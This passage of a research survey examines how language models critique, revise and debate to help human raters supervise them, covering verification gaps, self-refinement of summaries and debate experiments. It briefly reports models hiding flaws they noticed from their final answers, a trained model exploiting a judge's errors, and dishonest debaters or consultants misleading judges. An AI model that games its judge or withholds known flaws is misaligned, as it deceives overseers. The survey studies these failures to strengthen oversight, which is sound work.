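In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small language model whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions followed from its premises. Half did not, but the model answered "yes" every time. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and tested it on argument structures it had not seen. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion, the probe scored the valid one higher about 96% of the time. In a control where the invalid conclusions used essentially the same words as the valid ones, the figure was still about 90%, so word choice alone cannot explain the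 probe's success.

Most of this information was also present in the model's output. The relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" ranked the conclusions correctly 89% of the time, but "yes" was always more probable. Shifting the threshold by the same amount for every conclusion raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. A model's scores can therefore contain a distinction that is missing from its stated verdict. The 2022 study avoided this problem by comparing scores.

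The same study also gives reason to doubt claims of hidden knowledge. When models wrote ordinary answers, ten simple features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. The summaries in the 2022 gap test were also ordinary answers, and Saunders and colleagues did not compare their discriminator with a baseline that used such features. The discriminator selected better summaries than the critiques did, but this does not establish that the model had identified the flaws its critiques left out.

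### Whether checking is still easier than answering

Most later research compares generation with verification, which corresponds to the gap between G and D. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models write 128 answers to each question and score them, then kept only the high-scoring answers. Their generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. They also calculated a relative gap, which divides the gap by the room for improvement. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time and filtering raises this to 70%, the gap is 10 points and the relative gap is 10/40, or 25%.

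On mathematics problems, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used to train the model, as long as the model reasoned before scoring. On factual questions, the gap was below one percentage point at every model size. On small Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained from filtering. One model with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 percentage points, while smaller models in the same family gained almost nothing. So a task that is easier to check in theory is not always easier for a given model to check.

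Song and colleagues tested only base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models, most of them trained beyond the base stage, on nine benchmarks, including 3-SAT. The newer reasoning models gained very little from checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family and 73% of those from DeepSeek's models, but in only 1–2% of answers from two older families.

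Models gained more when a model from a different family checked their solutions, partly because models tend to accept solutions that resemble their own. This complicates the 2022 study's case for using one model as both writer and critic, since a critic with the same information as the writer may also miss the same flaws.

More recent systems still show a gap between recalling a fact from memory and recognizing whether it is correct. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked GPT-5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it gave the correct score 50% of the time. When they proposed a score instead, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. More reasoning did not close the gap.

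The near-zero gap on factual questions in *Mind the Gap* comes from a different test, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with this result. Song and colleagues' method chooses only among answers the model has produced, whereas Davidson and colleagues supply the correct answer. Davidson and colleagues also trained models on invented facts and found that a model learns to recognise a fact before it can recall it, so the gap depends on how often the fact appeared in training. Neither result applies directly to summaries, because the model has the source and doesn't have to rely on memory.

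### Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

The 2022 finding holds only in part. Later models still reach correct verdicts on texts without identifying the error, but asking a model to list errors can improve its verdicts. None of the later studies repeats the original comparison, which used two answers per question and had a person judge the severity of the critiques, so the size of the CD gap in current models is unknown.

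*LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) reported an early sign of the problem. When asked to look for one type of factual error in a summary and ignore the rest, models flagged summaries with any type of error.

*SummExecEdit* (Thorat, Laban and Wu, 2024) tested whether models could both detect and explain errors, using 4,241 summaries, half of which contained a planted error. Claude 3 Opus had the best joint score, 0.49. It detected 67% of the flawed summaries, and its explanations of those earned 73% of the available marks. It had an advantage because it was one of the two models that wrote the planted errors. The researchers also examined 350 faulty explanations from the tested models and found that 45% attributed the error to an unrelated part of the summary or document. A rater who checked such a critique would find nothing wrong with that part and might pass the summary.

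Models probably reached some of these correct verdicts without detecting the error. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, flagged 87% of the flawed summaries, more than any other model. But its overall accuracy was only 54%, so it must also have flagged about 80% of the sound ones. Its explanations earned 31% of the marks. Counting its correct verdicts as knowledge it failed to express would greatly overstate what it detected.

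Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, found a case in which stating the flaws helped models identify flawed summaries. They asked four models to describe every unsupported claim in a summary, and counted the summary as flawed if the model listed at least one. They also asked each model directly whether the summary was consistent with its source. The list-based verdicts scored higher on F1, which combines the share of flawed summaries found with the share of flagged summaries that are flawed. Direct questions produced fewer false alarms but missed more flawed summaries.

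This contradicts the 2022 result less than it appears to. A model that answers "consistent" too readily may only have a badly placed threshold, like the one that always answered "yes". Saunders and colleagues compared scores, which do not depend on a threshold. Writing the critique first also does not always help. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), models that gave a verdict before a critique were the most accurate in five of eight settings.

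The best model found 67% of the errors, and 66% of the errors it listed were real. Models most often missed claims that were true but absent from the source. When people replaced such claims with false ones, GPT-4o caught 88% of the false claims, which suggests that it had been relying on its general knowledge. A model might miss the claim about falling visitor numbers in the Harwick summary for the same reason.

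More recent models also vary widely in how well they explain correct verdicts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, had seven models choose between a sound answer and one with a planted error, mostly on exam questions. On a set of hard cases, the share of correct verdicts whose stated reason identified the real error ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The samples were small, and Gemini's true share could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 78%. Another model graded the reasons, and a human check found that it was sometimes too strict, especially about omissions.

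Models sometimes also state a flaw in their written reasoning but leave it out of the final answer. *RPCBench* (2026) is a benchmark of people's requests for recommendations that rest on faulty premises. Seven reasoning models identified the faulty premise only in their reasoning in 6,625 of 31,172 responses (21%). A rater who sees only the final answer would not learn of the flaw from it.

Models often have trouble even detecting omissions. A separate set of hard cases from Li and colleagues included 30 pairs in which the worse answer left out an important qualification, as the Harwick summary leaves out the March deadline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest accuracy on the whole set, at 76%, but chose the better answer in only 37% of these pairs. Llama 3.3 70B did best on these pairs, at 57%, when guessing would give 50%.

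## Models that revise their own summaries

Critiques can also guide refinement, in which a model revises its own answer. Saunders and colleagues tested this in 2022 as a further check on their critiques. If a critique contains real information about a flaw, a model should revise the answer better with it than without it.

### Revising with and without a critique

The test compared conditional refinement, which uses a critique, with direct refinement, which does not. The model had learned both from the same human rewrites, because the team taught direct refinement by removing the critique from half of the examples. The direct revisions therefore also imitated rewrites that a person had made to address a particular flaw.

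The researchers strengthened both methods with best-of-N selection, producing several candidates and keeping the one that scored best. For conditional refinement, the model wrote N critiques, then revised the answer once using the critique with the highest helpfulness score. For direct refinement, it wrote N revisions and kept the one with the lowest critiqueability score. Because some answers needed no fixing, the model could also keep the original if its critiqueability score was lower. The researchers measured the win rate against the original answer, which the study elsewhere bases on raters' comparisons.

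With the larger models, both kinds of revision clearly beat the original answers. Small models gained little or nothing, and they did exceptionally badly at revising from a critique when they couldn't keep the original. Conditional refinement appeared to do better than direct refinement, but only when the model could choose among several critiques. More critiques seemed to help further, though the results were noisy.

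Choosing among critiques takes computing power. With roughly the same amount, the model could write eight answers from scratch and keep the best, which worked about as well as revising from a selected critique. Writing eight direct revisions of one answer and keeping the best may have done better. The 2022 test therefore shows that large models can use their own critiques, but not that a written critique is the best way to improve an answer.

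The gap between detecting flaws and stating them could explain this. Suppose the model's best critique of the Harwick summary is about the word "unanimously". A revision based on that critique will correct the word and probably nothing else. Among eight direct revisions, one may restore the March deadline, and the critiqueability score may rank it above the others even though no critique mentioned the deadline.

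### The dispute over self-correction

In 2023, Madaan and colleagues popularised a simpler version of the idea in *Self-Refine*. A single model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it, guided only by its instructions. Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* that this assumes the model can evaluate its own output. They note that Self-Refine's tests included tasks with automatic measures, such as the share of maths problems solved. In some tasks the critique was easy to get, such as checking that an acronym started with the right letters.

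Huang and colleagues replied later that year with *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. In *What's Wrong?*, Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2024) cite it for the finding that methods for correcting reasoning errors often make results worse without oracle labels, which are outside information about whether an answer is right. A model does not have this information in ordinary use.

A little arithmetic shows why these labels matter so much. Suppose a share a of the answers is right at first. Revision fixes a share f of the wrong ones and spoils a share h of the right ones. The share of right answers then changes by

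f(1 − a) − ha

If 80% of answers are right, a model that fixes a fifth of its wrong answers and spoils a twentieth of its right ones has a net gain of 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.8 = 0. With an oracle label, the system stops whenever the answer is right, so h, the share of right answers spoiled, is zero and revision can only help. Saunders and colleagues' option of keeping the original served a similar purpose, but it relied on the model's own score, so it could fail when that score was wrong. For a given fix rate, the more accurate a model already is, the smaller the share of right answers it can spoil before revision lowers its accuracy.

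### What the source document adds

A model that rechecks its own summary can compare each claim with the source text, whereas a model that rechecks a maths solution has only the problem and the same abilities that produced the mistake. The source is not new information, because the model also had it when it wrote the summary. Rechecking may still help if it is easier to check one claim against a document than to choose and condense what matters in it.

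In *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*, Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025) compared revision with and without the source article. They took 819 news summaries from a collection built by altering names and relations, and had GPT-4o mini correct them with two existing systems, CoVe and RARR. Both systems write questions about the summary, answer them and rewrite the summary to match. The answers came from the model's memory, web searches or the original article. An automatic classifier then estimated how likely each revised summary was to contradict the human-written one. Using the article instead of the model's memory lowered the average estimate from 40% to 19% for RARR and from 42% to 18% for CoVe. With web searches, the average was 30% or more.

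Most of these errors were planted, so the experiment is better evidence for the value of the source than for a model's ability to correct itself. It also showed that revision can damage a summary. One altered summary said that an old image from the James Webb Space Telescope had allowed "biologists" to see distant galaxies. With search results as evidence, CoVe replaced the news with an explanation that the telescope is not designed for biological observations. RARR, whose instructions included worked examples, stayed much closer to the original wording.

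Access to the source can also hinder a model once it knows what to fix. Kirstein and colleagues had GPT-4 look for nine types of error in meeting summaries, using a separate copy of the model for each type. Another copy revised the flawed summaries, and GPT-4 ranked the results (lower is better). The flawed originals had an average rank of 6.75. Revisions based on explanations of the errors averaged 3.75, compared with 4.74 when the reviser also received the transcript. Revisions made with the transcript tended to be repetitive and lack detail, according to GPT-4's reasons for its rankings. But the result depended on what GPT-4 was asked to judge. When it scored the same kinds of revision on separate qualities, it rated those made with the transcript as more informative, at 3.36 against 3.14 out of 5.

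### Training a model on its own corrections

Revising every summary is slow because the model has to write, check and rewrite. In *Learning from Self Critique and Refinement for Faithful LLM Summarization*, Hu, Koppula and colleagues at Apple (2025) propose doing this work once, during training. Their method, SCRPO, turns a model's critiques and revisions into pairs of better and worse summaries. It then trains the same model to prefer the better ones, without human labels or a stronger teacher model.

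For each document, the model goes through these steps:

1. It writes a summary.
2. It splits the summary into single facts and labels each as entailed by the document, contradicted by it or neutral. The hallucination score is the share of facts that are not entailed.
3. If the score is above zero, it revises the summary, using the list of unsupported facts as the critique and changing as little as possible.
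4. After several rounds, the method picks one pair. The rejected summary is the original with the highest score. The chosen summary is the revised version of the original with the lowest score above zero.

Two of the roughly five facts in the Harwick summary are unsupported (the unanimous vote and the falling visitor numbers), so its score is 2/5, or 0.4. If a second attempt left out the visitor numbers but kept "unanimously", one of its four facts would be unsupported and its score would be 0.25. SCRPO would correct the second attempt and pair it with the first attempt as originally written.

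The score covers only facts that a summary states, so neither summary loses points for omitting the March deadline. The method also does not check the revised summary again before using it as the better example, so training will reward any new error the model introduces while revising.

The training method is a variant of direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs without a separate reward model. For a document x with chosen summary y⁺ and rejected summary y⁻, it maximises the average of

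log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)]) + α log π(y⁺|x)

As before, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before training and σ turns a difference into a probability. The first term is the formula for the reward model in RLHF, with β log(π/π₀) in place of the reward. A summary's reward therefore measures how much more likely the model has become to write it.

The first term depends only on how the chosen summary's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. With β = 1, suppose training doubles the probability of the chosen summary and halves that of the rejected one. The value inside σ is then log 4, and σ gives 0.8. It also gives 0.8 if the chosen summary becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. The second term, weighted by α, counters such a drop in the chosen summary's probability by rewarding a high probability for that summary.

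#### Results and baselines

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, to write one-sentence summaries. They used 10,000 documents from each of three collections. XSum and CNN/DailyMail contain news articles, and SAMSum contains invented chats between friends and family. MiniCheck, a small model that tests whether a document supports a statement, scored faithfulness from 0 to 1:

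| Method | XSum | CNN/DailyMail | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.701 | 0.715 | 0.437 |
| Critique and revision of each new summary | 0.722 | 0.746 | 0.470 |
| Training on pairs ranked by critique, without revision | 0.738 | 0.752 | 0.487 |
| Training only to imitate the revised summaries | 0.735 | 0.763 | 0.498 |
| SCRPO | 0.761 | 0.806 | 0.523 |

GPT-4 also rated faithfulness from 1 to 5, and its ratings rose by 0.20 to 0.25 points with SCRPO. SCRPO scored highest with both GPT-4 and MiniCheck, but their scores differed on how faithful the summaries were. The original model's GPT-4 score was about the same on SAMSum as on XSum, while its MiniCheck score was far lower on SAMSum.

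Two earlier training methods, MPO and SCOPE, barely changed the original model's scores. Both normally begin with training on human-written summaries, but Hu and colleagues skipped that step because they were comparing methods that need no human labels. The comparison is fair for that setting but does not show how SCRPO would compare with the full methods.

Training on revisions beat revising each new summary, which is surprising because the same model critiques and revises in both cases. An experiment by Hu and colleagues counts against the explanation that SCRPO does better because it picks its pairs from several attempts. When they built pairs from a single summary and its single revision, with no selection, the trained model scored 0.828 on XSum, while the same kind of revision applied directly to new summaries reached only 0.722. They suggest that training combines what the model knows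 about faithfulness across many documents. A correction that fails on one document can still be part of a pattern that the model learns from thousands of others.

Both judges rated that version the most faithful on all three collections, but the team did not adopt it. Its summaries were less relevant, with GPT-4-based relevance ratings falling from 4.18 to 3.97 on XSum. A model that has learned to be cautious may leave out more, and a faithfulness score does not measure what is missing.

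Two examples in the paper show what revision can get wrong. A news report says that a candidate to lead the Organization of American States, which has 34 member states, claimed 17 of the 18 votes he needed. The original model wrote that he had the support of "17 out of 18 member states", and the revised summary kept the mistake. The trained model got it right. In a report on New Zealand's 2005 election, Labour won 50 seats and the National Party 49. The original summary wrongly put Labour one seat short of a majority. The revised summary removed that error but called the result "a tie".

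#### The human check

Six people compared summaries from the original model and from SCRPO for 80 XSum articles. They judged SCRPO's summary more faithful in 24% of comparisons and the original model's in 1%, with 75% tied. Under the instructions, any summary with an unsupported claim was unfaithful, and two unfaithful summaries counted as a tie. Each win therefore means that only the winning summary was faithful, so the share of faithful summaries was 24 − 1 = 23 percentage points higher with SCRPO. The results don't show in how many ties both summaries were faithful and in how many both were unfaithful.

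People also chose which summary better covered the important points without needless detail. SCRPO won 31% of these comparisons and lost 28%, so its gain in faithfulness did not visibly reduce overall quality. The test did not include summaries that the model had revised individually, so the claim that training beats revision rests on the automatic scores.

The method also needs a model that is good enough to start with. On XSum, models with 3 and 7 billion parameters improved, but those with 0.5 and 1.5 billion became much less faithful. SCRPO trains a small model on its bad revisions as if they were improvements, whereas Saunders and colleagues' small models could decline a bad revision.

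### Critiques that lead to better revisions

Wadhwa and colleagues argue that finding and explaining errors in one step is too hard for smaller models. In their method, MiniCheck first marks the sentences that the source does not support. A critic model then quotes the faulty words in each marked sentence, explains the error and suggests a fix, and a third model edits the summary.

The detector, MiniCheck, greatly improved the critiques of a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. The test used interview summaries whose errors human annotators had already described. When the model reviewed every sentence without the detector, its critiques matched 1% of these errors, because it had learned to answer "no error" almost every time. When it reviewed only the sentences MiniCheck had marked, its critiques matched 58%. GPT-4's critiques matched 76% without the detector and 61% with it, because MiniCheck failed to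 mark some sentences with errors that GPT-4 could have found.

On the interview summaries, the full method with Llama 3 raised GPT-4's faithfulness rating by 0.33 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.20 for direct revision. On a second set of summaries, the gains were 0.04 and 0.08, respectively. The share of summaries in the second set that passed MiniCheck rose by 24 percentage points, but MiniCheck had also chosen the sentences to fix, so this gain partly measures how well the system revised text to pass its own detector. When GPT-4 instead compared each revised summary with its original, it rated 14% of the revisions better and 4% worse.

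Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, reward a critic for what happens after the critique. For each answer, the critic writes four critiques, and the answering model writes five revisions from each. A judge model compares every revision with the original answer twice, swapping their order. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the average over these ten comparisons is the critique's utility, CU. Training moves the critic towards

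p*(c) = p(c) exp(CU(c)/β) / Z

where p(c) is the probability it originally gave to critique c, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.5, a critique with utility 0.9 gains on one with utility 0.4 by a factor of exp(0.5/0.5), or about 2.7.

GPT-4 scored the revised summaries from 1 to 10. With critics based on Llama 3 8B, the results were:

| Summary | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.52 |
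| Revised without a critique | 7.46 |
| Revised with an untrained critic | 7.60 |
| Revised with a critic trained on critiques that a judge model preferred | 7.30 |
| Revised with a critic trained on the success of revisions | 7.74 |

Most of the improvement came without any critique, as the 2022 results would suggest. Training on successful revisions improved four of the five critics on summaries, and the fifth became slightly worse. The gains were clearer in mathematics and code.

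People also compared the critiques and revisions on 40 answers for each of five tasks. For summaries, they preferred the trained critic's critiques in 75% of cases and those of a much larger model, Llama 3 70B, in 10%. They preferred the revisions resulting from the trained critic's critiques in 40% of cases and those resulting from the larger model's in 15%, with 45% tied. Across all tasks, people liked the critic trained on preferred critiques better than the other two rivals, but it did not produce better revisions. Its critiques tended to analyse errors at length but give vague advice about fixing them.

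A model revising its summary uses a critique as an instruction, but a rater needs a claim that can be checked. A critique that helps the model can therefore mislead the rater. Suppose a critic wrongly objects that the Harwick summary names the wrong school. The model rereads the passage about the school, finds that the name is right and adds the March deadline it had missed. The false critique earns a high utility because the revision is better, and Yu and colleagues' reward does not depend on whether the critique was true.

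### Faithful but incomplete

The easiest way to fix an unsupported claim is to delete the sentence containing it, but this also removes anything else the sentence says. Yun, Oh and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *ReFeed* by scoring summaries on three qualities. Faithfulness is the share of sentences without factual errors. Completeness, their name for coverage, is the share of the source's key facts that the summary includes. Conciseness is the share of sentences that contain a key fact.

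Two of the three sentences in the Harwick summary contain an error, so its faithfulness is 33%. If the key facts are the closure, the split vote, the repair cost, the school and the March deadline, the summary includes three of the five, so its completeness is 60%. Deleting the two faulty sentences raises faithfulness to 100% but cuts completeness to 20%, because those sentences also contain the closure and the cost. Replacing "unanimously" with the split vote and cutting only the visitor numbers also raises faithfulness to 100%, and it raises completeness to 80%.

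Yun and colleagues had a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters revise summaries from nine kinds of source, using different feedback. An evaluator based on GPT-4o gave these scores:

| Feedback or method | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original summaries) | 78.0 | 46.4 | 76.4 |
| Faithfulness only | 80.7 | 45.9 | 80.4 |
| Completeness only | 80.4 | 62.0 | 79.0 |
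| Conciseness only | 76.7 | 44.2 | 86.3 |
| All three at once | 80.1 | 56.0 | 83.6 |
| Wadhwa and colleagues' method | 81.2 | 42.8 | 76.7 |
| ReFeed | 82.7 | 60.0 | 83.4 |

Yun and colleagues ran Wadhwa and colleagues' method with their own detector, which made summaries more faithful but lowered their completeness by 3.6 points. They conclude that targeting one quality harms the others. Their results support this for conciseness and, more weakly, for faithfulness. But feedback on completeness alone improved all three qualities, and its average of 73.8 was slightly higher than the 73.2 from giving all the feedback at once.

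ReFeed gives feedback on all three qualities and trains a smaller model to question that feedback. A larger reasoning model first worked through examples, using the best of 13 summaries of each document as its goal. The researchers told it to reject mistaken feedback and to go back when fixing one flaw created another. They then trained the smaller model on the 7,713 examples in which the revised summary improved on all three qualities. The feedback, the selection of examples and the final scores all used the same evaluation method with different underlying models, which favours a system trained to score well on it.

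A human check makes the result more credible. Three postgraduate students evaluated revisions for 15% of the test documents. In their evaluations, ReFeed raised faithfulness from 77.4 to 87.3, completeness from 42.8 to 54.2 and conciseness from 80.6 to 88.7. Their agreement was only moderate. They did not evaluate Wadhwa and colleagues' method or the feedback on single qualities, so the losses of completeness in the table are based only on GPT-4o's evaluations.

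### What revision leaves for the rater

When a model revises its own summary, it removes the flaws it can detect and fix. The rater should then have fewer flaws to find, but those that remain may be harder to notice. If the same model also writes critiques for the rater, it will tend to miss what it missed before, so its critiques may help least with the remaining flaws.

Suppose 40 of every 100 summaries are flawed and a rater catches half of them, so 20 flawed summaries pass. After the model revises its summaries, only 20 are flawed, but the rater catches just a quarter of those. Readers then get 15 flawed summaries instead of 20. However, the rater now catches 5 flawed summaries instead of 20, so the verdicts give much less information for training about what the model still gets wrong. If sound summaries always passed, the rater's overall accuracy would rise from 80% to 85%, even though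 the rater had become worse at spotting flaws.

These numbers are invented, because none of the experiments measured how well people judge revised summaries. Where people took part, they compared or scored texts and critiques to find the better system. Besides the checks by Hu, Yu and Yun and their colleagues, Vladika and colleagues had 25 people rate ten revisions from each of their two systems. Kirstein and colleagues had six annotators rate 200 summaries to check GPT-4's scores, which matched the annotators' 89% of the time. Wadhwa and colleagues relied on automatic scores for their main results.

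Saunders and colleagues also expected training a model on repeated rounds of human edits to become less useful as models grew stronger, though they thought it could be powerful while the model's own computing ability was the limit. The method depends on people being able to write the improvements themselves, whereas a critique only requires them to recognise that a flaw is real.

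## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

A rater may not have time to check a critique against a long source. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate, in which a second AI system does part of the checking. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge decides between them. Each system has a reason to expose the other's false claims. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that the method favours the truth only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

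### Two advocates and one judge

Testing debate requires questions that the debaters can answer and the judge cannot. Many experiments take them from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a collection of multiple-choice questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens, mostly science fiction stories. The question writers read the whole passage before writing questions about it. Readers under tight time limits could answer only half of the questions, so skimming and keyword searches are often not enough. Overall human accuracy was 93.5%. Debate experiments keep only the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer, and assign one to each debater, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

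Suppose the judge cannot see the Harwick article and has to decide where swimming lessons will take place next summer. One debater argues for the high school and quotes "Swimming lessons will move to Harwick High School". The other argues that the article does not say, and quotes the rest of the sentence, "until March, when the school starts its own building work". This rebuttal works as a critique because it includes the words the first debater left out, so the judge can confirm the omission without the article.

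The judge has to know that a quotation is genuine, so in later experiments the software marks quotations whose exact words appear in the source. These verified quotes have the same limit as GopherCite's, because the first debater's selective half-sentence would also pass the check.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for an assigned answer and the judge asks questions. The assignment is random, so the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. A consultant assigned to the high school would quote the same half-sentence, and the judge would have to think to ask how long the lessons will stay there.

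### Two negative results in 2022

The first studies of debate on QuALITY found no benefit. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the passage. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 crowd workers, who had 90 seconds with the passage for each question. They alternated between seeing the passage alone, the passage with the excerpts, and the passage with both excerpts and arguments.

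On the largest group of questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the passage alone, 73.3% with the excerpts, and 71.7% with both excerpts and arguments. On the other questions, too, the excerpts helped, but adding the arguments did not. In a survey, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them.

The writers had worked separately, so neither argument answered the other. Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). One question was about the main concern of an alien ship. In both answers, the ship wanted to deliver its passengers unharmed, but in the wrong one it was delivering them to bounty hunters. The rebuttal's writer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove that, but the writer also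 quoted the ship's statement that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers, which a judge can check.

The judges were the 16 best performers from a trial group of 32. They had five minutes for each judgment and could decline to answer. After reading the arguments and rebuttals, they answered 72.2% of questions correctly and 20.7% wrongly. With only the passage and the excerpts, they answered 74.8% correctly and 17.5% wrongly. These differences were not statistically significant. When the payment scheme discouraged judges from answering unless they were at least 75% sure, between 13% and 14% of answers were wrong, with or without the arguments and rebuttals.

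In both studies, the comparison group also had the excerpts that the rival writers had picked to support their sides. The results therefore show that the arguments added nothing beyond the excerpts. Having two rival writers may still be useful, because the excerpts they picked raised accuracy by four to ten percentage points in the first study.

### Judges who see only quotations

Michael and colleagues, at New York University, hid the story from the judge and removed the time limit. Their 19 participants, who included 12 members of the university's debating team and 6 of the researchers, served as both debaters and judges. On each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. A consultant had twice as much space, so judges could receive the same amount of text per round in both formats. After each round, the judge could ask questions and continue, or stop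 and give a verdict.

Judges stated how probable they thought each answer was. If p is the final probability a judge gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue, the judge's score was

log₂ p − 0.05t

A judge who stops immediately and gives each answer 50% scores −1. A judge who is nearly certain of the right answer scores close to 0, but one who gives it only 5% scores about −4.3, so confidence in the wrong answer lowers the score sharply. Another round is worthwhile only if it multiplies the probability given to the right answer by at least 2^0.05, or about 1.035, for example by raising it from 80% to 83%.

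The team ran 413 sessions, some of them with the language model GPT-4 as debater or consultant:

| Advocates | Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

When the advocates were human, judges scored 10 points higher with debate than with consultancy (p = 0.04). Human debate was also the only condition in which judges scored better on average than if they had stopped immediately. Human debates were shorter than consultancies (2.7 rounds versus 4.0) and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

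The team's analysis of wrong verdicts suggests why an opponent helps. In 52% of wrong verdicts in human consultancies, the judge failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. A debate opponent can supply such evidence, but in 46% of wrong verdicts in human debates, the honest debater had not used the evidence well. Each percentage is based on only about 25 sessions.

GPT-4 was a weak debater. In its debates, 35% of the quoted text repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. As a consultant, it was also bad at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time.

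The team did not randomly assign sessions to the four conditions. It began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not introduce consultancy until June, and the mix of participants changed over those months. The team could only partly control for this.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a similar benefit with models as debaters. The debaters were a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo. A second copy of the model, which could not see the story, picked the most persuasive of 16 versions of each argument (best-of-16 selection). This selection made debaters more persuasive than revising their arguments in response to critiques did. Debates and consultancies both lasted three rounds and had a limit of 900 words.

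In the main test, 21 people made 953 judgments on 47 questions. They were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. On a separate set of 24 questions, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Khan and colleagues expected people who could read the whole story to be right at least 89% of the time, so debate may have closed most of the gap between judging without the story and judging with it.

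In tests with model judges, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. Training a model to win debates might therefore make it more truthful. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) later tested this kind of training on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. A model trained without an opponent quickly learned to exploit the judge's errors, while debate training kept the judge accurate. But without constraints on the players, the critic may learn to exploit the judge instead.

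### What changed between the failures and the successes

The four studies with human judges differ in several ways at once:

| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | 5 minutes per judgment | Quotations only | Quotations only |
| Advocates | Hired writers | Hired writers | Mostly student debaters | GPT-4 Turbo |
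| Chance to rebut | None | One | Until the judge stops | Two further rounds |
| Comparison | Same excerpts, no arguments | Same excerpts, no arguments | Consultancy | Consultancy |
| Accuracy with debate and comparison | 71.7% and 73.3% | 72.2% and 74.8% | 84% and 74% | 88% and 78% |

Michael and colleagues suggest that open-ended debates, questions from the judge and the hidden story all helped. Later tests give little support to the first two. Khan and colleagues' human judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript. With model judges, accuracy was highest after one or two rounds. In the first study, judges did about equally well with time limits of 60 and 120 seconds.

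More skilled debaters probably help. Human judges were less accurate when Khan and colleagues used weaker models as debaters, though the judges were answering different questions. But lack of skill probably doesn't explain the failures of 2022. Members of Parrish's team graded a sample of the arguments and rebuttals, and the average score was above 7 out of 10.

Khan and colleagues ran debates with arguments only, with quotations only and with both, using a model as judge. The judge was least accurate with arguments only, because a dishonest debater could invent things, and most accurate with quotations only, which suggests that free prose helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. In a survey of 16 of the human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

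This agrees with the earlier finding that excerpts help and arguments do not. Neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues gave human judges both sides' quotations without the arguments, so their successes do not overturn the 2022 results. They tested instead whether two advocates are better than one who may be lying.

Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat. Suppose a judge accepts a correct consultant's answer with probability a and rejects a wrong one's with probability b. If the consultant is right a share q of the time, the judge's accuracy is

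qa + (1 − q)b

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, accuracy is 75% when the consultant is right half the time. If the consultant is right 88% of the time and the judge trusts it just as much, accuracy rises to 86%, above the 84% for human debate. An ordinary assistant that hasn't been told to defend a wrong answer may well be right that often. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies with human judges, calls for more rigorous baselines and concludes that it is hard to help people who can already see the output of an AI that is usually right.

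*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a stronger baseline called double consultancy, with a model as the judge. The judge reads an argument for each answer, but neither consultant has seen the other's argument, so there is no rebuttal:

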